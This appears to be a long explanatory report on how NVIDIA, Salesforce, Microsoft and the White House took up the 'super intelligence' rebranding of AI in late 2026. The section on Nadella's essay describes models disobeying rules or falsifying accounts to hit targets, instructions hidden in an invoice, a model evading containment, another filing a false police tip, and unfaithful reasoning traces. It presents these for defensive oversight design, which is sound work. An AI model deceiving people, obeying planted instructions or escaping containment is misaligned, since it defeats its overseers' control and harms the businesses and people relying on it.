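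NVIDIA disclosed more about an earlier commitment. In 2025 it joined the National Science Foundation in a $152 million project to build open AI models for scientists. Crowdfund Insider's *NSF, NVIDIA Launch $152M Partnership for Open-Source AI Models* reports that the foundation would contribute $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million, and that the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, would lead the work. Anyone can ask the institute whether NVIDIA's share arrived. The October pledge is 13 times as large as that share, and NVIDIA named no recipient for it.

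NVIDIA also does not appear to have signed a contract for the $1 billion. The memorandums of December 2025 were too early to cover it and were only statements of intent. The timetable is "the next five years", with no yearly amounts, so NVIDIA could leave most of the spending until 2030 or 2031 and still meet its commitment. It did not announce any duty to report on progress. If the spending fell short, the government would have no obvious way to recover the difference, and outsiders might not notice the shortfall because they don't know how NVIDIA is pricing its equipment and services.

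By early December there was no clear sign that NVIDIA had delivered any of the $1 billion. On 2 December it published a blog post on the Genesis Mission's first year. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* reports from the post that hundreds of projects were chosen from more than 5,000 proposals, which Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, called the largest response in the department's history. The article describes NVIDIA as having "committed" computing resources and expertise, which does not show that it had delivered them. But only eight weeks of the five years had passed. If the money were spread evenly, NVIDIA would have owed about $31 million by then, and universities often take more than eight weeks to sign an agreement.

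### How large it is for NVIDIA

Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $200 million a year. NVIDIA's revenue in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in January, was about $216 billion, so the annual amount is about 0.09% of revenue, or roughly eight hours' worth.

Research spending is perhaps a fairer comparison, since the pledge is for research. According to an NVIDIA handout, the company's research and development budget for the same year is $17.1 billion, most of it spent in the United States. The pledge would add about 1.2% to that, or a little over four days of the company's research spending.

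The actual cost could be even lower. NVIDIA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, has been above 70% in recent years. If NVIDIA gave the whole $1 billion as equipment valued at its selling price, the equipment might cost less than $300 million to make, or under $60 million a year. That is the low end of the range, and a pledge mostly in cash would cost nearly the full amount.

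The pledge still matters to the scientists. An extra $200 million a year is a lot next to a funding call worth $293 million in all, and the processors are just as useful to a university laboratory whatever they cost to make. But a company of NVIDIA's size could make the pledge without giving up anything else it wanted to do, so it is only weak evidence of a sacrifice for the administration's sake.

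### Work already under way

NVIDIA has worked with the US national laboratories for more than two decades. In October 2025, before the Genesis Mission existed, it announced that it and Oracle, a software and cloud company, would build the Energy Department's largest supercomputer for scientific research at Argonne. NVIDIA described the Argonne machines as the foundation for a larger collaboration in science, energy and national security. It was also supporting seven new systems at Argonne and Los Alamos in New Mexico. In September 2026 Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, was using NVIDIA's quantum software to shorten its design work.

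Constantin describes these projects separately from the three uses of the $1 billion, which suggests that NVIDIA offered them as background. The three uses do not include national laboratories. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, describes the plan as embedding NVIDIA's hardware and software across the top national laboratories. That description fits the earlier projects better than the terms of the new pledge.

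Still, some overlap is possible. Oracle is a cloud provider serving a government need at Argonne, so continued support for its work there could count under the third use. Support for universities could also include academic programmes that NVIDIA already runs. NVIDIA has not published what it would have spent without the pledge, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the $1 billion is new.

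### The link to the renaming

The pledge and the term "super intelligence" appeared together, but they probably have different origins. The pledge grew out of the Genesis Mission, which NVIDIA had supported since 2025 under the name of AI. NVIDIA could have made the same commitments and still called the technology AI. The new term was just over two weeks old, and NVIDIA very likely started planning the commitments before the term existed.

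Trump's "enemy" post is an especially poor explanation for the money, even though it appeared on the same day. Constantin's report on the pledge was online by 11.02 a.m. Washington time, three minutes before the White House published *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). NVIDIA and the White House had evidently coordinated their announcements, and NVIDIA would not have arranged a five-year commitment in one morning. The post could at most have led to a few late changes in wording, and there is no evidence that it did.

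OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that the White House did not make endorsing the name a condition of taking part. OpenAI pledged $200 million to the same consortium on the same day, but declined to comment when reporters asked about the rebranding.

The choice of words still seems a deliberate courtesy to the president. In one short statement, Huang named Trump, repeated the summit's slogan about a golden age and used the president's preferred term. The Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *英伟达承诺5年投入10亿美元助力美国“超级智能”，深度参与“创世纪计划”* (2026), noted that NVIDIA and other large technology companies were increasingly calling AI "super intelligence", in line with the administration's preference. NVIDIA had reasons to want goodwill in Washington, including its interest in the rules on chip exports. But its press office may simply have matched the language of its host, the White House, which was bound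 to use the new term.

If so, NVIDIA was more consistent than the White House, whose web page with the summit's fact sheet still had a menu entry called "Lead the World in AI". But in November, NVIDIA did not use "super intelligence" in its summary of the release of Nemotron for Science, a package of open models and data for researchers who want to build AI agents. The banner at the top of its newsroom also still read "Artificial Intelligence Computing Leadership from NVIDIA".

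## Salesforce renames AIforce, 9 October

On Friday 9 October, the day after NVIDIA's announcement and Trump's "enemy" post, Marc Benioff put the government's term into a product name. "The era of Super Intelligence is here. AIForce is officially SIForce," he wrote on X, as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce renames AIForce to SIForce as Trump's AI rebrand spreads*. Benioff's company, Salesforce, sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which helps businesses keep track of their customers. Benioff announced the change as already made, whereas Musk had only promised a new name.

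### What the product does

Salesforce describes AIforce differently from Stan and The News International, which both call it a platform for agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps. When Salesforce (2026) announced a partnership with Anthropic on 26 August, it called AIforce an "enterprise harness" that brings a business's data and workflows to any agent. *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) reports that the company presented AIforce as a "live interface layer" at its annual Dreamforce conference on 15 September. Salesforce has separate products for building and running agents (Agentforce) and for bringing a customer's data together (Data 360). AIforce connects both products, along with the business's data and workflows, to whichever AI tool an employee is using.

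After a call with a possible new customer, a saleswoman would previously have opened Salesforce and filled in its forms. She can now open an account for the customer, log her notes and update the record from Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns, according to *Salesforce announces AIforce, unlocking the power of its platform using composable agents* (Dotson, 2026). She can also ask Anthropic's Claude to prepare her for the next meeting. Salesforce and Anthropic have written 37 sales skills for Claude, including meeting preparation and a review of how healthy a deal looks.

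Claude works out what she wants and which records it needs. It reaches them through standard connections such as the Model Context Protocol, which links AI models to outside programs. When Claude tries to change a record, the request goes through Salesforce, which applies the permissions and rules the business has set. If the saleswoman may not see another team's accounts, Claude should not be able to show them to her. Salesforce also says the companies supplying the models do not keep the business data the models use to answer.

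Users can also design their own screens by describing them in ordinary language. Patrick Stokes, Salesforce's president of applications and marketing, said this would let customers "break free of a shared user interface" (Kelly, 2026, *Salesforce wants enterprises to 'break free of a shared user interface'*).

Millward reports that Salesforce was trying to dispel concerns that AI would make its software obsolete because employees would work through a chatbot instead. AIforce gives the company a way to stay in business if that happens, because the chatbot would still need Salesforce's records and rules.

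This makes AIforce an odd product to name after super intelligence in either sense. In the Claude version, Anthropic's model does the reasoning, and Salesforce supplies the data, the rules and the means of acting on them. Benioff made the same division in August when he said that "deterministic systems don't reason", meaning conventional software like Salesforce's. At Dreamforce, Salesforce announced Koa, a reasoning model it built with NVIDIA, but Koa is for Agentforce.

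### Salesforce's earlier names

Salesforce often renames its products. It launched its first big AI brand, Einstein, in 2016 and moved its marketing to Agentforce in 2024. Fisher (2025) reports in *Elon Musk Questions the Name 'Salesforce'* that in June 2025 Musk questioned why the company was still called Salesforce, and that Benioff suggested Agentforce as a replacement. Gizmodo's *Salesforce CEO Mulls Changing Name to AI-Flavored 'Agentforce'* reports that someone later raised the idea as a joke and Benioff took it seriously.

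The company kept its name, but in October 2025 it added "Agentforce" to the names of about two dozen products. Sales Cloud, its main product for sales teams, became Agentforce Sales. Less than a year later it was Sales Cloud again, according to Dina (2026) in *Salesforce drops 'Agentforce' from product names, The Information reports*. Dina confirmed the change on Salesforce's website on 14 September. Headless 360 Platform, a name introduced only in April, went back to being Salesforce Platform. Dina notes that Agentforce's revenue had grown by more than 240%, so it was not failing. The website still promoted agents just as heavily, and Agentforce Sales still appeared further down the page as the name of a capability.

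Customers had complained about Salesforce's name changes well before October 2026. *Is Salesforce Renaming to Agentforce*, an article on Salesforce Ben, a site for people who work with the software, collected reactions to the possible new company name. Opponents seemed to outnumber supporters, and many were tired of new names. "Stop rebranding and renaming, we are sick of it," wrote Aron Pectoor, an analyst who works with Salesforce.

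Benioff used the name AIforce on an earnings call on 26 August and promised that people would hear a lot about it at Dreamforce, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce aims to be your enterprise AI harness, touts AIforce* (2026). Salesforce formally launched the product on 15 September, a day after Dina checked the website. Benioff renamed it on 9 October, 24 days after the launch.

The renaming was therefore less disruptive for Salesforce than it would have been for most companies. Few customers can have written training material about such a new product. In August Salesforce was still testing its Claude plugin with selected customers and expected to open it to others in September. Salesforce had also just undone many of its own names, so it had little consistency left to protect. Sales Cloud, with its long-standing customers, would have been much more disruptive to rename after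 a president's preferred term.

But habit does not explain why Benioff chose this name. His post began with "The era of Super Intelligence", and the September order's title is *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Both write "Super Intelligence" as two capitalised words. This is better evidence of a link to the order than the date of the post, because Salesforce could have been planning another new name anyway but is very unlikely to have matched the order's wording by chance.

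### What changed and what did not

Benioff's post changed the product's name from AIforce to SIforce. Stan points out that the company's name did not change. Benioff mentioned no new functions, prices or contract terms. A new name does not by itself alter a contract, so AIforce customers would be entitled to the same service under the new name.

The post set no timetable for changing the logo, product pages, help documents and sales material, which a full rebranding would also involve. Benioff did write "officially", and a chief executive can decide what to call a product. He also capitalised the "F", which Salesforce does not do in its own announcements. That may mean he wrote the post himself, without the branding department's help, but it is weak evidence.

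Business Insider, which first reported the change, observed that a new name does not show that a product is superintelligent in the technical sense. Stan repeats the point without a reply from Salesforce. The point is hard to dispute, since the product had the same abilities on 9 October as on 8 October. Salesforce could fairly answer that it was using the government's meaning, in which SI is just AI. The name would then be accurate, but buyers would learn nothing new from it.

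Benioff was still saying "AI" in public in December. On 2 December, when Salesforce published results for the quarter in which it had renamed the product, he told analysts about growing use of "our AI products", according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026). The same day Salesforce launched ChatGPTforce, a plugin that lets people consult and update Salesforce records from ChatGPT. The name follows the pattern of Claudeforce, the company's partnership with Anthropic, and includes neither "AI" nor "SI".

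Salesforce had not necessarily dropped the name SIforce, since a company can sell a product by that name and still refer to its products in general as AI. But Benioff had not adopted the new vocabulary as thoroughly as his post suggested. He said "AI" on a call with investors less than eight weeks after Trump's "enemy" post.

### What a product name commits a seller to

A product's name adds very little to a software company's contractual obligations. In its standard agreement with business customers, Salesforce has long promised that its services will work materially as their documentation describes. If the documentation for SIforce describes a way to update sales records from Slack, the customer is entitled to that. In its August announcement, Salesforce also told customers to "base purchasing decisions on products and services currently available". A buyer who took "super intelligence"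 as a promise of future features would have a hard time enforcing it.

Advertising law applies regardless of the contract's terms. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably, and if the misleading part is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. When an advertiser targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. Competitors can also sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute.

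The law allows boasting, which lawyers call puffery. A seller can advertise "the best coffee in town" because nobody can prove it true or false and sensible people do not rely on it, but must be able to back up a factual claim such as "contains no caffeine".

Context can turn a boast into a factual claim. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", and a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the slogan alone was an opinion. The court found that it became misleading when Papa John's ran it with advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough, because customers could then take "better" to refer to those differences. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what people bought.

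Salesforce's own announcements contain both kinds of claim. In its August headline, it called Claude "the #1 AI", which is close to puffery because nobody agrees on a single ranking. But it also said its Slack assistant was saving employees 8.1 million hours a year, and at Dreamforce it said Koa makes a third as many errors as leading models on CRM tasks. An outsider with the data could check those two figures, so they expose Salesforce to more legal risk than the name SIforce does.

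A product's name can also be a factual claim. In the 1940s the FTC objected to coats sold as "Alpacuna" because the name led some buyers to expect vicuña, a rare and costly wool, and the coats contained none. In 1946 the Supreme Court accepted that the name could deceive, but told the FTC to consider whether an explanation on the label would be enough without banning the name. Tesla's "Autopilot" is a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise at all times. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found the name misleading in December 2025, and Tesla then stopped using it to market its cars in the state.

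How far these cases apply to SIforce depends on what buyers think "super intelligence" means. Someone who knows only the technical sense could say that the name is a false statement of fact, as "Alpacuna" was. Salesforce could fairly point out that "super" is a common word of praise, that the federal government officially uses "super intelligence" for ordinary AI, and that the buyers are mostly businesses that try software before paying for thousands of employees to use it. Few of them would expect a tool for sales records to be smarter than every human. "Autopilot" was a more dangerous name because a driver could believe it and look away from the road.

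The answer could change if Salesforce put the name next to claims about performance. An advertisement saying that SIforce predicts better than any sales manager which deals will close would give "super intelligence" a specific meaning, much as the claims about sauce and dough did for "better". The answer could also change if Congress legally defined SI as requiring a minimum level of ability. If SIforce fell below that level, it would be named after a legal category it didn't belong to.

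Securities law protects investors, who may care about different things from customers. The main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact and misleading half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Shareholders who sue must also show, among other things, that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their loss. Courts regularly dismiss suits based on vaguely optimistic statements.

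Salesforce's December results include both praise, such as Benioff calling the quarter "exceptional", and factual claims, such as revenue of $11.63 billion. The company would be in serious trouble if it had invented the revenue figure. The shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading, which Wheatley attributes to a forecast of 8% to 10% sales growth for the next quarter, below what analysts had expected. To win a case over the name SIforce, a shareholder would have to show that the name had affected the share price, perhaps by persuading people that Salesforce had technology it lacked.

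### "AI washing"

Regulators have already punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice called AI washing after "greenwashing", the exaggeration of environmental virtues. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first such settlements, with two small investment advisers. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in an AI system that predicted which companies would do well, but it had not built that system. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not support the claim. The two firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

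Two later cases concerned people doing work that a company attributed to AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by saying the system removed the need for staff to take orders. People had to step in on most orders. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. According to the charges, he raised more than $42 million by saying AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors completed them by hand.

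The FTC has brought similar cases over advertising. DoNotPay sold an online service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's answers were as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In a test on general text, the tool was right 53% of the time.

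SIforce does connect customers to AI models, so it does not fit the usual pattern. Salesforce would be exaggerating how capable the technology is, whereas Nate's founder allegedly lied about whether the app used AI at all. DoNotPay is the closest parallel, because "robot lawyer" also implied a level of ability. But people know roughly what a lawyer does, and the FTC could ask whether the company had compared its service with one. Superintelligence has no agreed test, so the label is harder to prove or disprove, and therefore easier to defend as puffery.

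The FTC would also be unlikely to bring the first case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force and would have to argue that a company deceived the public by using the president's own term. The agency under Ferguson would still pursue false performance figures, as it did in Workado, so Salesforce would have to be as careful with those as before. A state attorney general, or a rival using the Lanham Act, would have fewer political reasons to avoid a case over the name alone, but would find it just as hard to show that buyers had taken it literally.

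## Satya Nadella takes up the term, 10 October

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, used "superintelligence" in September and "Super Intelligence" in October to mean different things. On 13 September, nine days before Trump announced the new name at the UN, Nadella wrote on X that "any pursuit of superintelligence" had to start from the principle that AI is not worth building unless it helps humanity and stays under human control. *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reported the post that evening.

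Nadella was using the word in its technical sense. He wrote of pursuing superintelligence, which implies that it does not exist yet, and in the same sentence he used "AI" for the technology being built now. He also wrote the word without a space, as Microsoft had when it named its MAI Superintelligence Team ten months earlier.

Nadella wrote the post in reply to Amodei's call for slower development, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of "embedded evaluators", testers who would work inside the laboratories. He also said that a handful of companies must not control the technology, and that businesses should keep control of their own knowledge instead of depending on a single AI provider.

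He made two other points that week that came up again in October. On 17 September he told a forum in Seattle that "we do not yet have the science of alignment", according to Prokerala's *AI must stay under human control* (2026). On the All-In podcast he described AI agents as an insider risk, according to InternetUA's *Сатья Наделла про майбутнє AI та нову еру Microsoft* (2026), a Ukrainian article of 18 September. Security staff use that term for people inside an organisation who could do damage by mistake, on purpose or because an outsider has taken over their login. The article gives the example of a model meant to improve a company's working capital (roughly, the money available for day-to-day business) that distorts the accounts to hit its target.

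### The October essay

On Saturday 10 October, Nadella published *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) on his personal website and on X. The essay bases a set of proposals on the comparison.

Nadella argues that engineers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but nobody can yet trace an AI model's behaviour in the same way to its training data or its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Businesses nonetheless give these models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He concludes that a business cannot rely on assurances from the model's maker and should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

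Nadella sets the problem of alignment aside and proposes to contain models with the methods that companies already use on powerful employees, such as checking identity, limiting privileges and logging activity. He says the controls must sit outside the model. Suppose a finance department instructs a model in writing never to change last year's accounts. The model might disobey in order to hit its target, or an attacker might hide a contrary instruction in a supplier's invoice. If the accounting system blocks the model from editing closed accounts, they stay unchanged in both cases. Nadella traces the rule to the 1970s, when security researchers held that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

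He is less confident about monitoring a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Nadella calls access to this text "non-negotiable". But he does not consider it dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's output consistently faithful. He also warns against relying on models to check each other, because a company can end up using one opaque system to monitor another.

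The essay ends with seven principles:

- No important outcome should depend on one model, and no model should be the only check on its own work.
- Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that a person can read.
- Companies should test the whole system continuously, including how it copes with failures and attacks.
- Each organisation should be able to set its own limits on a model's access and actions.
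- Whoever checks a system's results should not have to rely on the model that produced them.
- Companies should assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start.
- When a system fails, those affected should hear about it promptly, and the industry should learn which controls failed.

Under the sixth principle, an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. This is the "emergency brake" that made the headlines. It is useful, but somebody has to notice the problem in time, and stopping a model does not reverse a payment it has already made, so the limits on access would often matter more.

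Nadella names no recent incidents in the essay, but *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, mentions several hacks and an Anthropic model that submitted a false tip in a police homicide case. These incidents support his claim that a maker's assurances are not enough. But the model behind the Hugging Face breach had got around OpenAI's own containment, so outside controls can fail too. Nadella accepts that more advanced models will need more advanced containment and wants the industry to agree on standards for it, but he does not ask for legislation.

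### Which meaning he used

The next day, Siegler counted four uses of "Super Intelligence" in Nadella's post, including one in the title, and none of "AI". Nick Heer, who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, also counted four that day, and none of "artificial". Both counts are correct. But Siegler calls it a 500-word post, and it has about 800 words. Heer (2026), in *Satya Nadella and Marc Benioff, Toadies*, is wrong that Nadella otherwise just calls the technology "intelligence", because Nadella also uses "SI" once and "model" or "models" more than 25 times, by far his most common word for it.

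Nadella now uses the term in the government's sense, writing of "today's Super Intelligence systems" and saying businesses are already deploying them. He compares their abilities with those of traditional software, whereas Bostrom's definition compares a system with people. The title also echoes the September order's, though Nadella could have taken the phrase from Benioff's post the day before. He applies the term more narrowly than the order does, since he is writing about frontier models and the software around them, and is unlikely to want an emergency brake for a film recommender.

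Nadella's argument does not depend on the name. Every step would still follow if he had written "AI" in all five places, and he had made the comparison with insiders before Trump proposed the new term. The argument would be harder to defend if "super intelligence" were meant in its technical sense. Ordinary security methods might contain an office agent that sometimes breaks rules, but they are much less likely to contain a system far more capable than the people guarding it. Such a system might find flaws the guards had missed or talk them into letting it out.

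Some reporters still used the term "artificial intelligence". CNBC's story that day, which Heer quotes, describes a call for safeguards on "advanced artificial intelligence systems". Others blurred the two senses of the new term. The headline of Free Press Journal's *'Trust The Model The Least'* has Nadella warning of "superintelligence risks", with "superintelligence" as one word. A reader could easily think he meant machines that do not exist yet, when he was writing about software that companies use now.

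### "He named it"

Nadella briefly explained his choice of words in an interview with Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor, published on 21 October. "He named it," he said of the president, adding that it was "as good a name as anything as far as I'm concerned". Quasim (2026), in *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*, describes this as a defence of the term, which overstates his support. Musk had called the new name better and Bezos had said he liked it, but Nadella gave no reason to prefer it to the old one.

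His answer is still unusually direct evidence of where an executive got the word, because he said outright that the name was Trump's. For Salesforce and NVIDIA, the link to the government has to be inferred from dates, borrowed phrases and the setting of an announcement. Nadella did not say that anyone had asked him to use the name or that he feared the consequences of refusing, so it is unclear from the interview whether he was flattering the president, as Heer believes, or just using a label he thought harmless.

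He spent more of the interview on control. He said that scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve with more computing power and data, had worked far better than he imagined in 2018, but that "alignment seems elusive". Microsoft was responding, he said, by putting controls outside the model, using several models and making systems less opaque.

### The company's vocabulary

Nadella published the essay under his own name, on a site he uses for his notes on technology, and did not announce a new name for anything. There is little sign that Microsoft changed its product names, contracts or web pages to use the term.

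Microsoft's main AI product was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for its office software. Microsoft was still selling it under that name on 22 October, when Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s AI strategy* put it at more than 30 million paid seats. The name contains neither "AI" nor "SI", so Microsoft had little to change, and keeping the name doesn't show what it thought of the order. The same is true of Agent 365, which Microsoft sells to businesses for managing AI agents.

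Suleyman's division is a better test because it is called Microsoft AI. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, still used that name two days after the essay, when reporting that Suleyman and Musk had both responded to Nadella's post. Two days is little time to rename a division, but Nadella had not promised a new name, as Musk had for his company in a single sentence. The MAI Superintelligence Team was named before the order, so its name is not evidence of support for Trump's term.

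Nadella did not keep to the new vocabulary. By 16 November he was saying that "AI-first product building is unforgiving" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*). Two days later, Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quoted a report from The Verge in which he called himself "AGI-pilled", meaning that he had come to take artificial general intelligence seriously, at least in its effects on the economy. That term includes "artificial", the word Trump wanted to get rid of. Benioff also went back to "AI", but he had put the new term into a product's name, while Nadella's essay had not renamed anything at Microsoft.

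### What Microsoft committed itself to

Nadella's use of the new term did not commit Microsoft to anything, and he wrote his safety proposals as advice rather than commitments. Several begin with "we must" or "we need to", and it is often unclear whether "we" means Microsoft, businesses that use AI or the whole industry. Others are addressed to "orgs". The essay does not contain the word "Microsoft" or give any date, budget or contract term. Constantin reports the principles as things that companies should do.

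Each proposal would need more detail before anyone could hold Microsoft to it. Nadella calls for "timely disclosure" of failures, which could mean a day or three months. He wants an authorised person to be able to stop any model, but does not say whether every customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, will have such a control or how fast it will work. Microsoft could bind itself with a clause in its standard contract that gives customers that control and sets a deadline for telling them about incidents.

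Nadella had been more specific in September, when he said Microsoft would publish the "Code of Conduct" behind its own MAI models the next day for public consultation, according to Prokerala's *AI not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity* (2026). Anyone could check whether Microsoft had kept that promise. Nadella made it before he took up the new term, which is another reason to treat the choice of words and the safety policy as separate matters.

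Microsoft would have a lot to do if it applied the October principles to itself, because it makes models, uses other companies' models in its products and runs them for customers. As a model maker, it would have to accept that customers should not rely on its assurances that MAI models are safe. As a user, it would need readable records of what the agents inside its own business do. The accord, which Microsoft did not sign, leaves the controls with the companies that train and deploy frontier models, while Nadella would give the businesses that use the models their own means of control. The two approaches are compatible, and a customer would be safer with both.

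### Siegler's objection

Siegler calls the essay Nadella's latest "self-serving" proposal. He thinks Nadella wants to take the job of protecting people from AI away from the frontier model makers, and that Microsoft would happily do that job and considers itself uniquely suited to it.

Nadella recommends establishing identity, limiting privileges and logging activity. Microsoft sells software for all three, including Agent 365, a product for the kind of oversight he describes. His first principle, that no important outcome should depend on one model, favours a cloud company that offers models from several makers over a lab that mainly sells its own. If customers came to treat models as interchangeable and untrustworthy parts, more of the value would move to the systems around them, which are Microsoft's traditional business. InternetUA reports that Nadella made a similar commercial argument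 in September, saying that application makers cannot hand their whole profit margin to model makers.

Siegler overstates one part of Nadella's proposal, which would not take safeguards away from model makers. According to Quasim, Nadella says companies should not rely only on the safeguards built into models and need further layers outside them. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep training their models to behave well, and Nadella's controls would matter when that training failed.

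Nadella would profit if people took this advice, but there is also a good case for it. If nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave, a business that gives one access to its accounts needs some way to limit the damage, whoever sells it. The principle that a program should not control its own permissions is about half a century old and predates Microsoft's interest in selling tools for AI agents. According to InternetUA's summary of the podcast, most incidents come from ordinary mistakes, such as badly configured software and exposed access keys, which conventional security can prevent.

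His interest may show more in what he left out. He says no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence needed to judge it, but he does not say the same about a single company. A customer could run a Microsoft model on Microsoft's cloud, check it with a second Microsoft model, and keep the logs in Microsoft's software. With the right settings, that arrangement could satisfy all seven principles while still leaving the customer reliant on Microsoft's assurances.

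## SI.gov and the spread of the name, October to December

SI.gov, the White House's website for its super intelligence policy, was online by Tuesday 13 October, two weeks after the September order and three days after Nadella's essay. NVIDIA, Salesforce and Nadella had all adopted the new term before the site appeared.

### When the site opened

SI.gov probably opened on 12 or 13 October. The earliest stored copy is from the 13th, which alone doesn't rule out an earlier opening. But the site keeps its images in a folder with a long identifier, and identifiers of this type usually begin with the time they were created. This one gives 11.09 a.m. in Washington on Monday 12 October. The picture that appears when someone shares a link to the site dates from about forty minutes later.

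The White House could still have used the address earlier for something simpler, such as forwarding visitors to its existing site, AI.gov. If so, it was not publicizing this. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a running log of checks on government web pages, records that the words "super intelligence" did not appear on the White House home page on 5 October.

Preparations had begun by 6 October, two days before NVIDIA's announcement. AI.gov later displayed logos with "SI GOV" in their file names and identifiers dating from that day. An archived copy of AI.gov from 8 October still had the old title, so most of the public change probably came after that, though visitors may have seen the new logo sooner.

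SI.gov therefore cannot explain what NVIDIA, Salesforce and Nadella did between 8 and 10 October, or Musk's promise on 4 October. Officials could have told companies about the site privately, but there is no evidence that they did. The order, the White House summit and Trump's posts had already given executives plenty of reason to use the term.

### What the White House put on it

The White House says on the home page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that America is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it. It argues that whoever builds the largest SI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security rewards. The page does not define super intelligence. Calling it a race suggests that nobody has super intelligence yet, which fits the technical sense of superintelligence better than the government's.

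The policies on the site are older than the name. The White House features three executive orders that Trump signed as AI policy in 2025: the Genesis Mission in November, and two in July, one on faster permits for data centres and one on exporting American chips, models and standards to allies. It now calls the export programme "The American SI Stack", although the September order let existing presidential actions keep their wording. It also credits Trump with the line "The United States of America is the Leader in SI", which is almost exactly what Vice President Vance said about AI in Paris in February 2025.

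Most of the rest concerns schools. A White House task force promotes SI lessons and training for pupils and teachers. The Presidential SI Challenge, which First Lady Melania Trump supports, is a national competition for students, educators and schools.

The only request to companies on the home page is a link to the Pledge to America's Youth, under which companies and other organisations commit resources to teaching young Americans about the technology. The White House launched the pledge in June 2025, and Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA were among the early signers. The pledge's web address still ends in "edai". The home page contains no request for companies to rename products or stop saying "AI".

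By early December the Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This was a more serious demand than adopting the new name, and companies could meet it without changing their marketing.

### The relabelling of AI.gov

The White House changed its older site, AI.gov, in stages. On 2 October, Inside the Suits found 45 uses of "AI" on the site and no uses of "super intelligence". The title was then "President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan". By 13 October it had changed to "President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan", and the page opened with the name of the September order.

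That version was only half finished and still had links to "AI Education" and the "Presidential AI Challenge", so for a time the White House promoted the same two programmes as AI on one site and as SI on the other. The version's description for search engines mentioned "SI initiatives" that included "youth education in artificial intelligence".

By 29 October AI.gov had the same title as SI.gov and no longer contained the term "AI". The White House had changed its menu entry "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI", though one link to "AI.Gov" remained. The White House had taken up to a month to apply the order to its most visible pages.

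### Which companies followed

Michael Dell, who runs the computer maker Dell Technologies, adopted the name more quickly than the White House did. On 30 September, the day after the order, he titled a product post on X "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence". On 2 October Musk wrote that "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", meaning formerly known as AI, was "acing accounting tests". Both men wrote before Trump's post calling people who used the old term "the enemy", so it cannot have prompted them.

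Most of the largest AI companies did not adopt the name. In early December, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI published a call for standards to keep people in control of the future. In a passage that Hashim and colleagues quote, they write "As we approach superintelligence", with the term as one word. They were using the technical sense, since they describe superintelligence as still to come, while the White House's name covers AI that OpenAI already sells.

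Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also used the word this way when he doubted that people could keep control of "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). OpenAI and Meta had both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but two months later their leaders still used "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond human ability.

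There is no sign that Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple or AMD renamed a product or division by early December. Some had little to rename, since Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have neither "AI" nor "SI" in their names, and Apple Intelligence already leaves out "artificial", the word Trump dislikes. But AMD and Google had names they could have changed, such as AMD's Ryzen AI laptop processors and AI Mode in Google's search engine.

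| How far the company went | Companies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed a company or product | Salesforce; SpaceXAI (promise only) | SIforce since 9 October; Musk's reply of 4 October |
| Used the term in its own communications | Microsoft, Dell | Nadella's essay; Michael Dell's product post |
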